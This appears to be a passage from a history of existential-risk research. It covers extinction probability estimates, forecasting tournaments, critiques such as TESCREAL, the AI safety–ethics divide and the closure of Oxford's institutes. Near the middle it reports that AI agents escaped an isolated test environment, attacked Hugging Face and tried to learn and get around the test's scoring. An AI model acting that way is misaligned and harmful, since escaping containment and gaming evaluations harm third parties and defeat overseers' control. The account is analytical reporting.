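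Ord's estimates reflect only his own judgement, which is therefore the main source of bias. He had worked alongside Bostrom for over a decade. For AI, he started from the common view among researchers that machines had about an even chance of outperforming people at almost everything within the century. His estimate of one in ten therefore implies about a one-in-five chance of catastrophe if such machines arrive. He based the one in five on the arguments about alignment, so people who reject those arguments have no reason to accept it. Ord warned that his figures could easily be wrong by a factor of three, which for AI means anything from about 3 to 30 per cent.

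In 2021, Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, divided the question into more steps. Each of his probabilities below assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

1. By 2070 people can build AI that plans and acts with advanced abilities (65 per cent).
2. They have strong reasons to build it (80 per cent).
3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use (40 per cent).
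4. Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do great damage (65 per cent).
5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost power (40 per cent).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95 per cent).

Multiplying these gives about 5 per cent. Readers can see exactly which step they dispute, but small disagreements compound. Lowering every step by ten percentage points gives 1.6 per cent, while raising every step by ten points, with the last capped at 100 per cent, gives almost 13 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

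Journalists reported many such estimates in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several from current and former employees of the leading AI companies. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 per cent but gave no timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

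These figures can't be averaged because they cover different periods and conditions. Irving gave his in a series of filmed interviews. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* (2026) reports that the makers of the series admit they found interviewees through their own contacts and that safety staff are over-represented.

### The persuasion tournament

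In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that studies how to improve predictions, tried to get worried experts and proven forecasters to agree. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes its Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October. About half of the 169 participants were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other dangers. The others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions over short periods. The tournament had four stages:

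1. Participants made forecasts alone.
2. They discussed them in teams with members of their own group.
3. Teams of experts joined teams of superforecasters, and the members tried to persuade one another.
4. Each combined team read another team's forecasts and reasons, and its members gave their final answers.

The organisers could pay for accuracy on questions that would resolve within a few years, but not on questions about 2100. For distant questions, they rewarded people who correctly predicted what other participants would answer. They also gave prizes for useful arguments. These rewards gave people a reason to take the distant questions seriously, but someone who didn't understand the danger could still win by predicting the other participants' answers well.

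By the end of the tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) notes that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill was supposed to bring the two groups' estimates together, but didn't.

One possible reason is that people who already fear a danger are more likely to make a career of studying it. The groups also began from different evidence. Many superforecasters started from the fact that very few events have come close to killing everyone, and wanted strong evidence before giving a risk estimate that departed from that record. Many AI experts thought the record was of little use for a technology without precedent. When people disagree about what counts as evidence, even months of argument can give them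 little reason to change their views.

The institute ran a smaller project in 2023 to test whether more time would help. Eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics spent eight weeks reading and debating. Their estimates barely changed, with the worried group ending at about 20 per cent for an existential catastrophe by 2100 and the sceptics at about 0.1 per cent. Much of the disagreement was about how soon the danger would arrive, since the groups were much closer about the next thousand years. Over that period, the median chance of a very bad outcome from AI was 40 per cent among the worried and 30 per cent among the sceptics.

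### How the short forecasts turned out

Thirty-eight of the tournament's questions had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, with superforecasters underestimating it more. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
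|---|---|---|
| AI's score on competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Participants were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Across all the questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025).

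The AI results give at most modest support to the experts' view of extinction risk. The experts gave the four outcomes an average probability of 24.6 per cent and the superforecasters 9.7 per cent, so a typical outcome was about 2.5 times as likely on the experts' view. By a rough calculation, a reader who began by trusting the groups equally should favour the experts by about 72 to 28 after one such outcome. If the four outcomes were independent, the odds would be about 65 to 1. But all four depended on progress in language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

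Even a reader who came to trust the experts completely would only move from 0.38 per cent to 3 per cent, and would have to assume that skill at predicting exam scores carries over to predicting extinction. A forecast of extinction combines a guess about how quickly AI will improve with a guess about what very capable AI will do. The benchmark results are good evidence about the speed of improvement, but nobody has scored a forecast of what very capable AI will do. The institute found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and how worried they were about the long term.

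Since 2025 the institute has also run a panel of experts who regularly answer new questions about AI. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that superforecasters expected faster progress than experts did. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, with 80 per cent success, by 2028. The median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Assuming that AGI, under a demanding definition, arrives before 2100, the superforecasters' median date for it was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. In 2022 the superforecasters had expected slower progress than the experts, so they seem to have learned from their mistake.

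The panel gives researchers a better chance to check forecasts, because many of its questions resolve within months or a few years. Its early results also show how easily wording can mislead. The institute had asked panellists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid. The average answer was 23 per cent, which the first report presented as the probability of rapid progress. But a panellist who was certain that exactly 23 per cent would choose "rapid" would also be certain that most would not. The institute corrected the report after critics pointed this out, as the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP* (2025) records.

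In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts with another 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, and that AI experts had also expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. The conclusion supports Todd's long-held view that AI deserves more attention, though he also reports that his own forecasts were too low.

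The dates in the AI Impacts surveys fit this pattern. The median date moved earlier in every new edition, by 19 years in total between 2016 and 2024. If researchers had used all their evidence well, new information should have moved it later about as often as earlier. Some of the change may be due to the wider range of conferences after 2022, but the simplest explanation is that the dates given in earlier editions were too late.

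### What reviewers say about the methods

In 2020, S. J. Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox reviewed ten methods that researchers had used to estimate the probability of existential catastrophes. The methods included surveys, individual judgement, mathematical models and inferences from humanity's survival so far. The three reviewers judged each method by its rigour, how it handled uncertainty, the resources it required and how helpful its results were for policy. They found no single best method, and their main criticism was that people in the field often repeated numbers from poor applications of a method when better ones were available.

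Seth Baum replied that easier methods tend to produce worse estimates. He also argued that a decision-maker doesn't always need a probability. For example, a government that would require safety tests whether the chance of disaster was 1 per cent or 10 has little reason to pay for a more exact figure, but one dividing a fixed budget between AI and pandemics needs at least a rough comparison of the two risks.

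*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) discusses similar weaknesses in forecasts of AGI, including how experts are chosen, how questions are framed and the experts' lack of track records. Someone who is excellent at training neural networks can still be bad at predicting how they will affect society.

Differing definitions of a catastrophe also cause confusion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts, held in late 2025. They judged that 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if AI development continued as usual. The study's examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, whereas Bostrom and Cirkovic's threshold for a global catastrophe was 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses. NDTV's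 *Will AI End Humanity?* (2026) reported the result as a single 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm. It placed this directly after the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 per cent chance that AI could kill everyone, which is a far worse outcome than the study's examples.

### What the field expected and what happened

The first AI Impacts survey included predictions about particular abilities, which are easier to check than a date for human-level AI.

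| Ability | Median forecast in 2016 | What has happened by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Translate common languages as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | About right |
| Write a good school essay | 2026 | Chatbots could do this by 2023 |
| Drive a truck | 2027 | A company began driverless deliveries in Texas in 2025, on limited routes |
| Write a bestselling novel | 2049 | No clear case |
| Work as a surgeon | 2053 | Not yet |
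| Find and prove theorems good enough for top journals | About 2059 | OpenAI published hundreds of manuscripts by an AI model in October 2026, though it warned that some results could contain errors |

The researchers' forecasts were most accurate on translation, where machines were already improving steadily, and least accurate on mathematics, if the new results hold up. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports that an international panel reached a similar conclusion about the whole period: few people had predicted, even five years earlier, where AI would be.

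The groups most concerned about superintelligence also failed to foresee the importance of large language models. Müller and Bostrom had asked respondents which research approaches would contribute most to high-level machine intelligence, allowing more than one choice. Of the respondents, 48 per cent chose cognitive science, 40 per cent neural networks, 37 per cent faster hardware and 36 per cent large datasets. Language models depend on the last three, but none of the 17 options mentioned learning from text. Participants in the AGI conferences expected high-level machine intelligence ten years earlier than the most cited authors did, but 46 per cent of them also chose whole brain emulation, which none of the most cited authors chose and which has contributed very little so far.

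Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that a machine able to understand language as well as an adult would probably already be able to do everything else people can do, or be very close to it. Chatbots have come close to that level, but for several years they still made elementary mistakes in long tasks. It is still unclear whether the remaining step is short, as he thought.

Some warnings about machine behaviour have held up better. Norbert Wiener feared machines that pursue a score at the expense of what people want, and Vernor Vinge doubted that anyone could keep a very capable machine confined. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. SMARTmania reports that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, mainly to find out how the test was scored and get around it. The incident fits both warnings, but it is much weaker evidence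 that advanced machines would try to take permanent control, because the agents had been set a hacking task and were mainly trying to do well in the test.

The predictions about superintelligence remain untested. The median respondent to Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would greatly surpass people in most professions within two years of high-level machine intelligence existing, and a 75 per cent chance within thirty. People still disagree about whether today's systems count as high-level machine intelligence, so they can't agree on when those periods start.

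## 2019 to 2026: Disputes over values, methods and influence

Critics have questioned the values, methods and funding behind the field's research, as well as its forecasts. Some of the sharpest critics had worked in the field. Carla Zoe Cremer had done research at Bostrom's institute, and Luke Kemp was at the Cambridge centre when they wrote their criticism. Émile Torres had published on existential risk for years before rejecting much of the field's outlook.

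### Three waves of research

Beard and Torres divide research on existential risk up to 2020 into three waves.

| | First wave | Second wave | Third wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started | Early 2000s | After 2009 | Mid-2010s |
| Outlook | Transhumanism | Effective altruism and longtermism | No single ethical view |
| What counts as an existential catastrophe | Extinction, or permanent loss of humanity's potential | Loss of a large part of the future's expected value | Often just extinction or the collapse of civilisation |
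| Typical method | Trace a disaster from a single cause | Estimate probabilities and compare problems | Study how connected systems fail |

Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord proposed the second-wave definition of existential catastrophe in 2015. It is based on the future's expected value, which is the average of how good each possible future would be, weighted by its probability. Under this definition, a world dictatorship could be an existential catastrophe even if people later overthrew it by luck, because its rise to power made most good futures unlikely.

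Many third-wave researchers care more about the people a disaster would hurt than about the future people it would prevent from existing. Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer who also campaigns on population, complained that the field preferred "sexy" risks, which strike suddenly, fit neatly into one discipline and flatter people's ideas about human ingenuity. AI fits that description well. She wanted more work on slow problems such as soil erosion, overfishing and shortages of fresh water.

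Beard and Torres warn that the waves are not separate groups and that none replaced the one before. Their own examples show the overlap. They place a scheme for preventing, containing and surviving disasters in the third wave, but Cotton-Barratt and Anders Sandberg helped write it, and Sandberg had been an Extropian. The third wave's interest in connected systems is also older than the first wave, since *The Limits to Growth* modelled population, industry and food together in 1972. The scheme also barely covers technical AI safety, which received much of the field's money.

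Both writers also have a stake in the third wave. Beard works at the Cambridge centre, where much of it took place, and the chapter credits Torres with one of the wave's concepts. Beard (2023) acknowledges in *Afterword* that others see the history differently. Although the scheme is a good guide to how the meaning of "existential risk" changed, it doesn't reliably show who worked on what.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

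In 2018 three scholars of disaster law and policy in Copenhagen, Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas, borrowed a method from disaster studies that separates a disaster into parts. For a very large volcanic eruption, the parts are:

1. **Hazard.** The eruption throws particles high into the atmosphere.
2. **Exposure.** The particles dim the sunlight that reaches farms around the world.
3. **Vulnerability.** People depend on each year's harvest and store little food.

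Suppose, with invented numbers, that the eruption destroys 40 per cent of a year's harvest and the world's stores hold 20 per cent of a year's harvest, leaving people short of a fifth of their usual food. Nobody can stop the volcano, but doubling the stores would close the gap. The same stores would help after a nuclear war or an asteroid impact, which could also block sunlight, so governments can prepare without knowing which disaster is coming. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) adds people's response as a fourth part. If frightened governments banned food exports, for instance, the whole shortage would fall on countries that import their food.

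A larger hazard can do less damage than a smaller one. In 2021 Lara Mani and two colleagues compared the 2010 eruption of Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland with the 1991 eruption of Pinatubo in the Philippines. Pinatubo's eruption was roughly a hundred times larger but did less than a fifth as much economic damage, because the Icelandic ash closed some of the world's busiest airspace.

The method is less helpful for ranking dangers, because almost every danger affects food, power or trade. It also works best for hazards that don't react. Storing grain doesn't change how a volcano erupts, but a hostile superintelligence could look for whatever weakness remained. The method is more promising for ordinary misuse of AI, since a hospital that can work without its computers is safer no matter who attacks them.

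Few researchers had taken up the Copenhagen paper by 2021. Cremer and Kemp counted 24 citations of it that May, compared with 1,046 for two of Bostrom's main papers on existential risk, although his had been out for longer.

### "Democratising Risk"

In a paper first released in 2021, Cremer and Kemp criticized what they called the techno-utopian approach, which combines transhumanism, a strong form of longtermism and total utilitarianism, the view that people should create as much well-being as possible. They thought few people held all three views, and that it was risky to let such a small group define the dangers facing everyone.

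Cremer and Kemp began with the definitions of existential catastrophe. Bostrom had come to include any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the highest achievable level of control over nature. As with the crunches in his 2002 paper, even a fair and lasting society could belong in the same category as extinction if it never reached that level. Ord's definition avoids this by leaving humanity's "potential" open. He proposed that people first make themselves safe and then decide together, in a "Long Reflection", what their potential is. Cremer and Kemp replied that nobody can identify every threat to humanity's potential without first deciding what that potential is. They suggested that researchers study the chance of extinction or global catastrophe separately from the ethics of which futures are good.

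They also offered an explanation for the field's interest in AI. Researchers who look for a single hazard that could kill everyone will tend to favour speculative ones, because there is less evidence to rule them out. Climate scientists have data that limit what they can plausibly claim, while someone describing a superintelligence has much more freedom. This probably contributed to the interest in AI, but it can't be the whole explanation, because molecular nanotechnology was just as speculative and still fell from near the top of the field's concerns.

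Another objection was that the field treated new technology as almost inevitable. Bostrom had conjectured that if technological progress continues, people will eventually obtain every important capability that is possible. Cremer and Kemp answered with an example from the Vietnam War, when the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon to disrupt enemy supply routes. A 1976 treaty banned hostile uses of weather modification, and research on it seems to have declined. They asked why the field preferred to adjust the order in which technologies arrive when governments could ban some of them.

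Cremer and Kemp also worried about what governments might do in the name of preventing extinction. In a 2019 paper, Bostrom considered a world in which a new invention lets almost anyone cause mass destruction. One of his remedies was for everyone to wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, monitored by officials. Cremer and Kemp pointed out that nuclear weapons had already led the United States to give the president sole power to order their use. They also cited a study that found natural disasters killed more people where governments had more emergency powers, even after accounting for the severity of the disaster.

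Their last complaint was about who took part. Most of the field was in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area. Of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association who answered a survey in 2007, 90 per cent were men. The field's wealthy donors often had advisory roles too. Elon Musk, for example, was on the Cambridge centre's advisory board.

When the paper came out, Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost friends and collaborators over it, partly because colleagues feared that donors would stop funding them or their institutes. Beard and Torres also suspected that researchers censored themselves out of this fear. Both accounts are evidence of that fear, but not of donors punishing critics.

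### Replies to Cremer and Kemp

Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if they count only their own living citizens. For example, cutting the risk of death by one in a thousand for 330 million Americans saves 330,000 lives in expectation. American agencies value a life at more than $10 million when they assess regulations, so the benefit is over $3 trillion. They also argued that longtermists should not ask democratic governments to go much beyond what such calculations support. Their argument answers critics who say the case for action depends on unusual values, though longtermist values may still affect which dangers researchers choose to study.

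The charge about technology was fairer in 2021 than it is now. Bostrom's plan for steering technology had always included slowing dangerous technologies, but few people in the field campaigned for a halt. In March 2023 thousands of people, including many AI researchers worried about extinction, signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The laboratories did not pause, which supports those who doubted that a ban would be easy.

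Bostrom had presented his hypothesis as a new way to weigh the benefits and risks of surveillance, and he acknowledged that a surveillance system could help a despot. But the paper also had a box of policy implications, which a government could quote without the caveats.

Cremer and Kemp wanted citizens' assemblies to judge the field's proposals and a wider range of people to do the research. They relied partly on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a diverse group of problem-solvers does better than a group of the best individuals. The mathematician Abigail Thompson had objected in 2014 that this result follows almost directly from the theorem's assumptions. The best individuals are effectively copies of one another, so they all get stuck in the same place. Democracies have also created some of the dangers the field studies, since the United States, Britain and France all built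 nuclear weapons.

None of this refutes the narrower claim that people who will bear a risk should have a say in whether to accept it. But future generations can't take part in an assembly, and people in other countries usually can't either.

### The TESCREAL argument

Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist whose job at Google ended in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. In April 2024 she and Torres published a more radical criticism in *First Monday*. They argued that a bundle of ideologies they called TESCREAL drives the pursuit of AGI. The letters stand for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians want to bring about Vernor Vinge's singularity, modern cosmists hope that people will merge with machines and spread through space, and Rationalists are the community that grew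 up around Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning.

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Eugenicists in the early twentieth century wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children.
2. Transhumanists took over the aim of improving humanity and replaced selective breeding with new technology.
3. The other ideologies grew out of transhumanism or share its members, its donors and its hope of a technological utopia.
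4. People from these groups founded or funded the main companies trying to build AGI.
5. Their project therefore repeats some of the harms of eugenics, because it concentrates power and hurts marginalised people while promising to benefit humanity.

The evidence for each link varies a great deal.

| Link | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Eugenics to transhumanism | The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was later president of Britain's Eugenics Society | The World Transhumanist Association condemned forced sterilisation and defended parents' free choice |
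| Transhumanism to Extropianism and singularitarianism | The same people argued for all three on the same mailing list | Very little |
| Cosmism to AGI | Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI, wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto* | Few other people building AGI have used the label |
| Transhumanism to Rationalism | Yudkowsky was an Extropian before he wrote his essays | Many readers came to the essays to learn how to reason better |
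| Transhumanism to effective altruism and longtermism | Ord worked at Bostrom's institute | Effective altruists first focused on global poverty, and Beard and Torres say they had no prior commitment to transhumanism |
| The bundle to AGI companies | Emails and investments connect it to DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic | AI researchers had wanted human-like machines since the 1950s |

The entry on effective altruism is awkward for the argument, because Torres helped to write the chapter that undermines it.

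Some of Bostrom's texts support the link with eugenics better than Huxley's biography does. In a 2002 paper, he listed "dysgenic" pressures among the possible crunches, because humanity might become less intelligent if intellectually talented people had fewer children. He played the danger down, since IQ scores were rising and genetic change was too slow to matter. In 2014 he and Shulman estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos might raise a child's IQ by up to about 11 points. Eugenicists also wanted to raise intelligence through heredity, but they were willing to coerce people, while Bostrom left the choice to parents. Critics reply that social pressure can also limit parents' choice, and that such selection still treats some lives as less worth having.

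In a 1996 email to the Extropians' list, Bostrom wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people, added that he liked the bluntness of the statement, and used a racial slur. In January 2023, after hearing that someone was searching the archives, he published the email himself with an apology in which he called it disgusting and rejected the slur. He did not say whether he thought genes contributed to differences in ability between groups, and left that question to others. Many readers concluded that he had not fully withdrawn the claim. On whether he supported eugenics, he wrote, "No, not as the term is commonly understood". Bostrom later reported on his website that an Oxford investigation had found that he did not hold racist views and that his apology was sincere.

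The email is good evidence that one of the field's founders held a racist belief in 1996 and was willing to express it to other transhumanists. It is much weaker evidence about his later arguments. No step in the argument of *Superintelligence* depends on race or on inherited differences between people.

James Hughes, a former director of the World Transhumanist Association, and Eli Sennesh replied in 2023, when Torres and Gebru were already using the acronym in public. They compared the TESCREAL argument to a conspiracy theory and pointed out that transhumanism has had a socialist wing as well as a libertarian one. The writer Ozy Brennan objected in 2024 that the label lumps together people who disagree about most things. On AI in particular, the label covers both Yudkowsky, who wants governments to stop AGI, and people who want to build it as quickly as possible.

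Another reply is that an idea's origin does not determine whether it is true. Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, who developed much of modern statistics, were eugenicists. Researchers now use their methods to find out whether a hiring program discriminates against women. The warning about losing control of machines also has sources outside the bundle, since Turing and Wiener gave versions of it before any of the modern movements existed.

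Knowing where an idea came from can still help researchers find mistakes it inherited. Someone who pictures intelligence as a single scale running from worms to Einstein to machines may have taken too much from IQ testing. But I. J. Good's argument doesn't require such a scale, only a machine that is better than people at designing machines.

Gebru and Torres also made an engineering argument, separate from the one about ancestry. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what loads it must carry, but nobody can list the conditions in which a system meant to do everything should work. They recommended building systems with defined purposes instead. Holden Karnofsky had argued for building tools rather than agents in 2012, and Eric Drexler had proposed separate AI services in 2019, so on this point the critics agree with people from the movements they criticise.

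### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Gebru and many other researchers in AI ethics also argue that attention to extinction risk takes time and money away from people whom AI already harms. For example, a faulty face-recognition match can put an innocent person in jail.

The word "safety" covers both concerns, which has caused confusion in politics. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares the White House's 2022 blueprint for an AI bill of rights with California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. The blueprint treated discrimination as a safety problem, while the bill dealt mainly with mass casualties and very large financial losses. A system could satisfy either document and fail the other. Vice President Kamala Harris raised the same issue around the time of Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023, when she described a woman whose abusive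 partner threatens her with deepfake photographs and asked, "Is that not existential for her?"

In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published experiments that tested part of the claim about distraction on more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read about AI causing a catastrophe became more worried about catastrophes, but no less worried about bias or misinformation. The result suggests that warnings about catastrophe do not distract the public from these other harms. The experiments did not test whether such warnings divert legislators' time or foundations' money, which are more limited than public concern.

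*Nature* supported the critics in a June 2023 editorial, telling readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and calling stories about extinction "fearmongering". Huw Price, who had co-founded the Cambridge centre, replied in *Big Bang, Low Bar*. He argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. In 1986, managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could damage the space shuttle *Challenger*'s seals, and the shuttle exploded with seven people aboard. An AI disaster might kill eight billion people, so by Price's principle even a much smaller chance of one would matter.

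Price concluded that people need only a modest case to ask researchers to look into a danger, but must be almost certain that the danger isn't real before asking them to drop it. He doubted that *Nature*'s editors had the expertise to be that certain.

He suggested the accident rate of commercial flights, about one in 10 million, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. The comparison is hard to use because that rate is per flight, and AI has nothing that corresponds to a flight. But even a one in 10 million chance of killing eight billion people means 800 expected deaths, which most governments would want to prevent.

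The principle is a good argument against ending the discussion, but it doesn't determine how much to spend on preventing extinction compared with preventing wrongful arrests, which have already happened. Price wanted researchers to work on both, and he thought rules adopted for today's systems could limit what people can do about later ones.

### How separate are the two communities?

Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often researchers in the two fields work together. They proceeded as follows:

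1. They collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences.
2. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model also judged relevant. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.
3. They labelled papers and authors as safety, ethics or mixed, depending on the keywords.
4. They linked authors who had written papers together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the set. This left 4,564 authors.

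They found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were within one field. If specialists from the two fields had chosen partners at random, the figure would have been about half. Of the pairs with one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9 per cent were within five links of each other, compared with 21.5 per cent when the researchers shuffled the labels at random.

The evidence for a divide is solid, but the study probably overstates it. In the network, 51 per cent of authors had a mixed record. The finding that 83 per cent of collaborations were between specialists in the same field therefore probably leaves out many collaborations involving these authors, who connect the fields.

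Roytburg and Miller also stress that the connections depend on very few people. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors were on 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths between the fields. (The abstract gives a similar figure for 5 per cent of papers.) But the figure was still 86.4 per cent with shuffled labels, so most of this concentration arises because a few people across the whole network write with a great many others, and it has little to do with the split between safety and ethics.

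### Proposals for shared problems

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared what the fields of AI ethics and AI safety study in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They took 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, many of them from the websites of laboratories and institutes. One of the two researchers sorted all the papers by the risks and remedies in their titles and abstracts.

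AI ethics and AI safety researchers both worry about systems that nobody can interpret, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. They often study the same problem for different reasons. Ethics researchers want a system's decisions explained so that, for example, a person who is refused a loan can challenge the refusal, while safety researchers want to detect a dangerous system before it fails. Ethics researchers also often involve the people a system affects in their research, but safety researchers almost never do.

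The abstracts have become more alike, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that researchers who write with AI tools may simply be starting to sound the same.

Roytburg and Miller recommend that the fields work on shared problems without first trying to agree about values. They suggest a test that a model would pass only if it both resisted attempts to make it misbehave and treated different groups fairly. They also propose using interpretability tools from safety research to look for bias, and asking the public which values a system should follow. These projects would need few resources to try, and researchers could join one without taking a view on the risk of extinction.

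Shared projects won't settle every dispute, because some remedies for one field's problems make the other's worse. If a company releases a model's inner workings, outsiders can check it for bias, but criminals can also remove its safeguards. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that some disagreements may need political negotiation because research can't resolve them. They leave open whether funding sources encourage the two sides to fight.

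## 2020 to 2026: Closures, new funders and state institutes

Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute on 16 April 2024, but not for lack of money. Open Philanthropy's £13.3 million grant of 2018 was the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy at the time, and the institute never spent much of it. By the time the institute closed, most work on advanced AI had moved to companies, charities and government bodies.

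### How the Oxford institute ended

In early 2020 the institute's biosafety researchers warned their colleagues about an outbreak in Wuhan and advised them to prepare to work from home. Others built a website forecasting the pandemic. Sandberg says it reached 10,000 users a day. Jan Kulveit, who led the project, wanted to forecast second waves around the world, and a donor offered to pay. But some of the money would have gone to outside software engineers, and getting the university to accept it was too difficult. Ough reports that the expansion never happened.

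Later that year the faculty stopped the institute from hiring staff or raising money. It allowed occasional exceptions, but by June 2022 the institute had shrunk to its 2017 size. When Bostrom published his old email in January 2023, Oxford suspended him while it investigated and barred him from contacting his colleagues. According to people who spoke to Ough, the university then refused to discuss the institute's future with the staff because that was a matter for the director. Bostrom returned in August, and within months the faculty had decided not to renew the remaining contracts. One researcher, Lewis Hammond, learned of the closure from a university IT worker.

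The former staff whom Ough interviewed believed that the faculty had meant to throttle the institute. Bostrom called its closure "a death by bureaucracy" in a statement that the Oxford Times reprinted. Staff had a joke unit of paperwork, "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails they had to read and write to get one small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

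Some former insiders thought the institute had caused much of this itself. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, its former administrator, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". In one minor case, staff bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, and the faculty ended up paying the monthly bill. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had run the programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his letter he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a poor delegator who put his own research ahead of the institute's relationship with Oxford. Someone passed the letter to the faculty, and Bostrom thought this set the institute back by about a year. Sandberg also concedes that the institute kept its informal structure too long as it grew and several times misjudged how the university would take its messages.

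These accounts are compatible, since a slow administration and impatient institute staff would each have made the other worse. The weakest part is the staff's claim about motive, which they inferred from the faculty's actions. Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)* pointed out that the faculty never made its reasons for the freeze public. Oxford told Bostrom that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute and that the email had played no part. This explanation is plausible, because the institute had outgrown the faculty that administered it and employed more non-philosophers than philosophers. But a shortage of administrators explains a freeze on hiring better than a freeze on fundraising, since new grants might have paid for more administrators.

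Senior staff had discussed saving the institute by joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the physics faculty, leaving the university, or hiring a chief executive to run the institute while Bostrom directed the research. They were reluctant to give up the Oxford name, and none of the plans worked. Toby Ord now works on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School, and Stuart Armstrong co-founded a company that is trying to develop safe AI. Sandberg joined the new Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research.

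### The other institutes

Ough mentioned Oxford's Global Priorities Institute as a similar organisation that had survived the same faculty's bureaucracy, but it also closed, at the end of July 2025. The institute gave no reason in its closing notice, so its closure doesn't show which account of the earlier one is right. The notice lists the 12 places where its trainee economists went next, including MIT and the London School of Economics, but not where its staff went.

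The institute had brought philosophers, economists and psychologists together in 2018 to ask how people could do the most good. Its researchers defended longtermism, but they also produced some of the most careful criticism of it. David Thorstad, for example, argued in a 2023 paper that people who think extinction is likely should often expect less benefit from preventing it. In a simple version of his argument:

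1. Each century of human life has the same value, *v*, and humanity has the same chance *r* of dying out in every century.
2. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. If *r* is 20 per cent, this comes to four centuries' worth.
3. Removing all of this century's risk raises the total to five centuries' worth, because the danger returns in the next century.
4. The gain is one century's worth whatever *r* is, so it is never astronomical.

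The usual reply is that the present is unusually dangerous. If the risk fell to one in a million per century after this one, removing a 20 per cent risk now would be worth 200,000 centuries. The case for astronomical value therefore needs evidence both that this century is dangerous and that later ones will be much safer. A funder in a hurry has little reason to pay for this research, but a university institute could support it.

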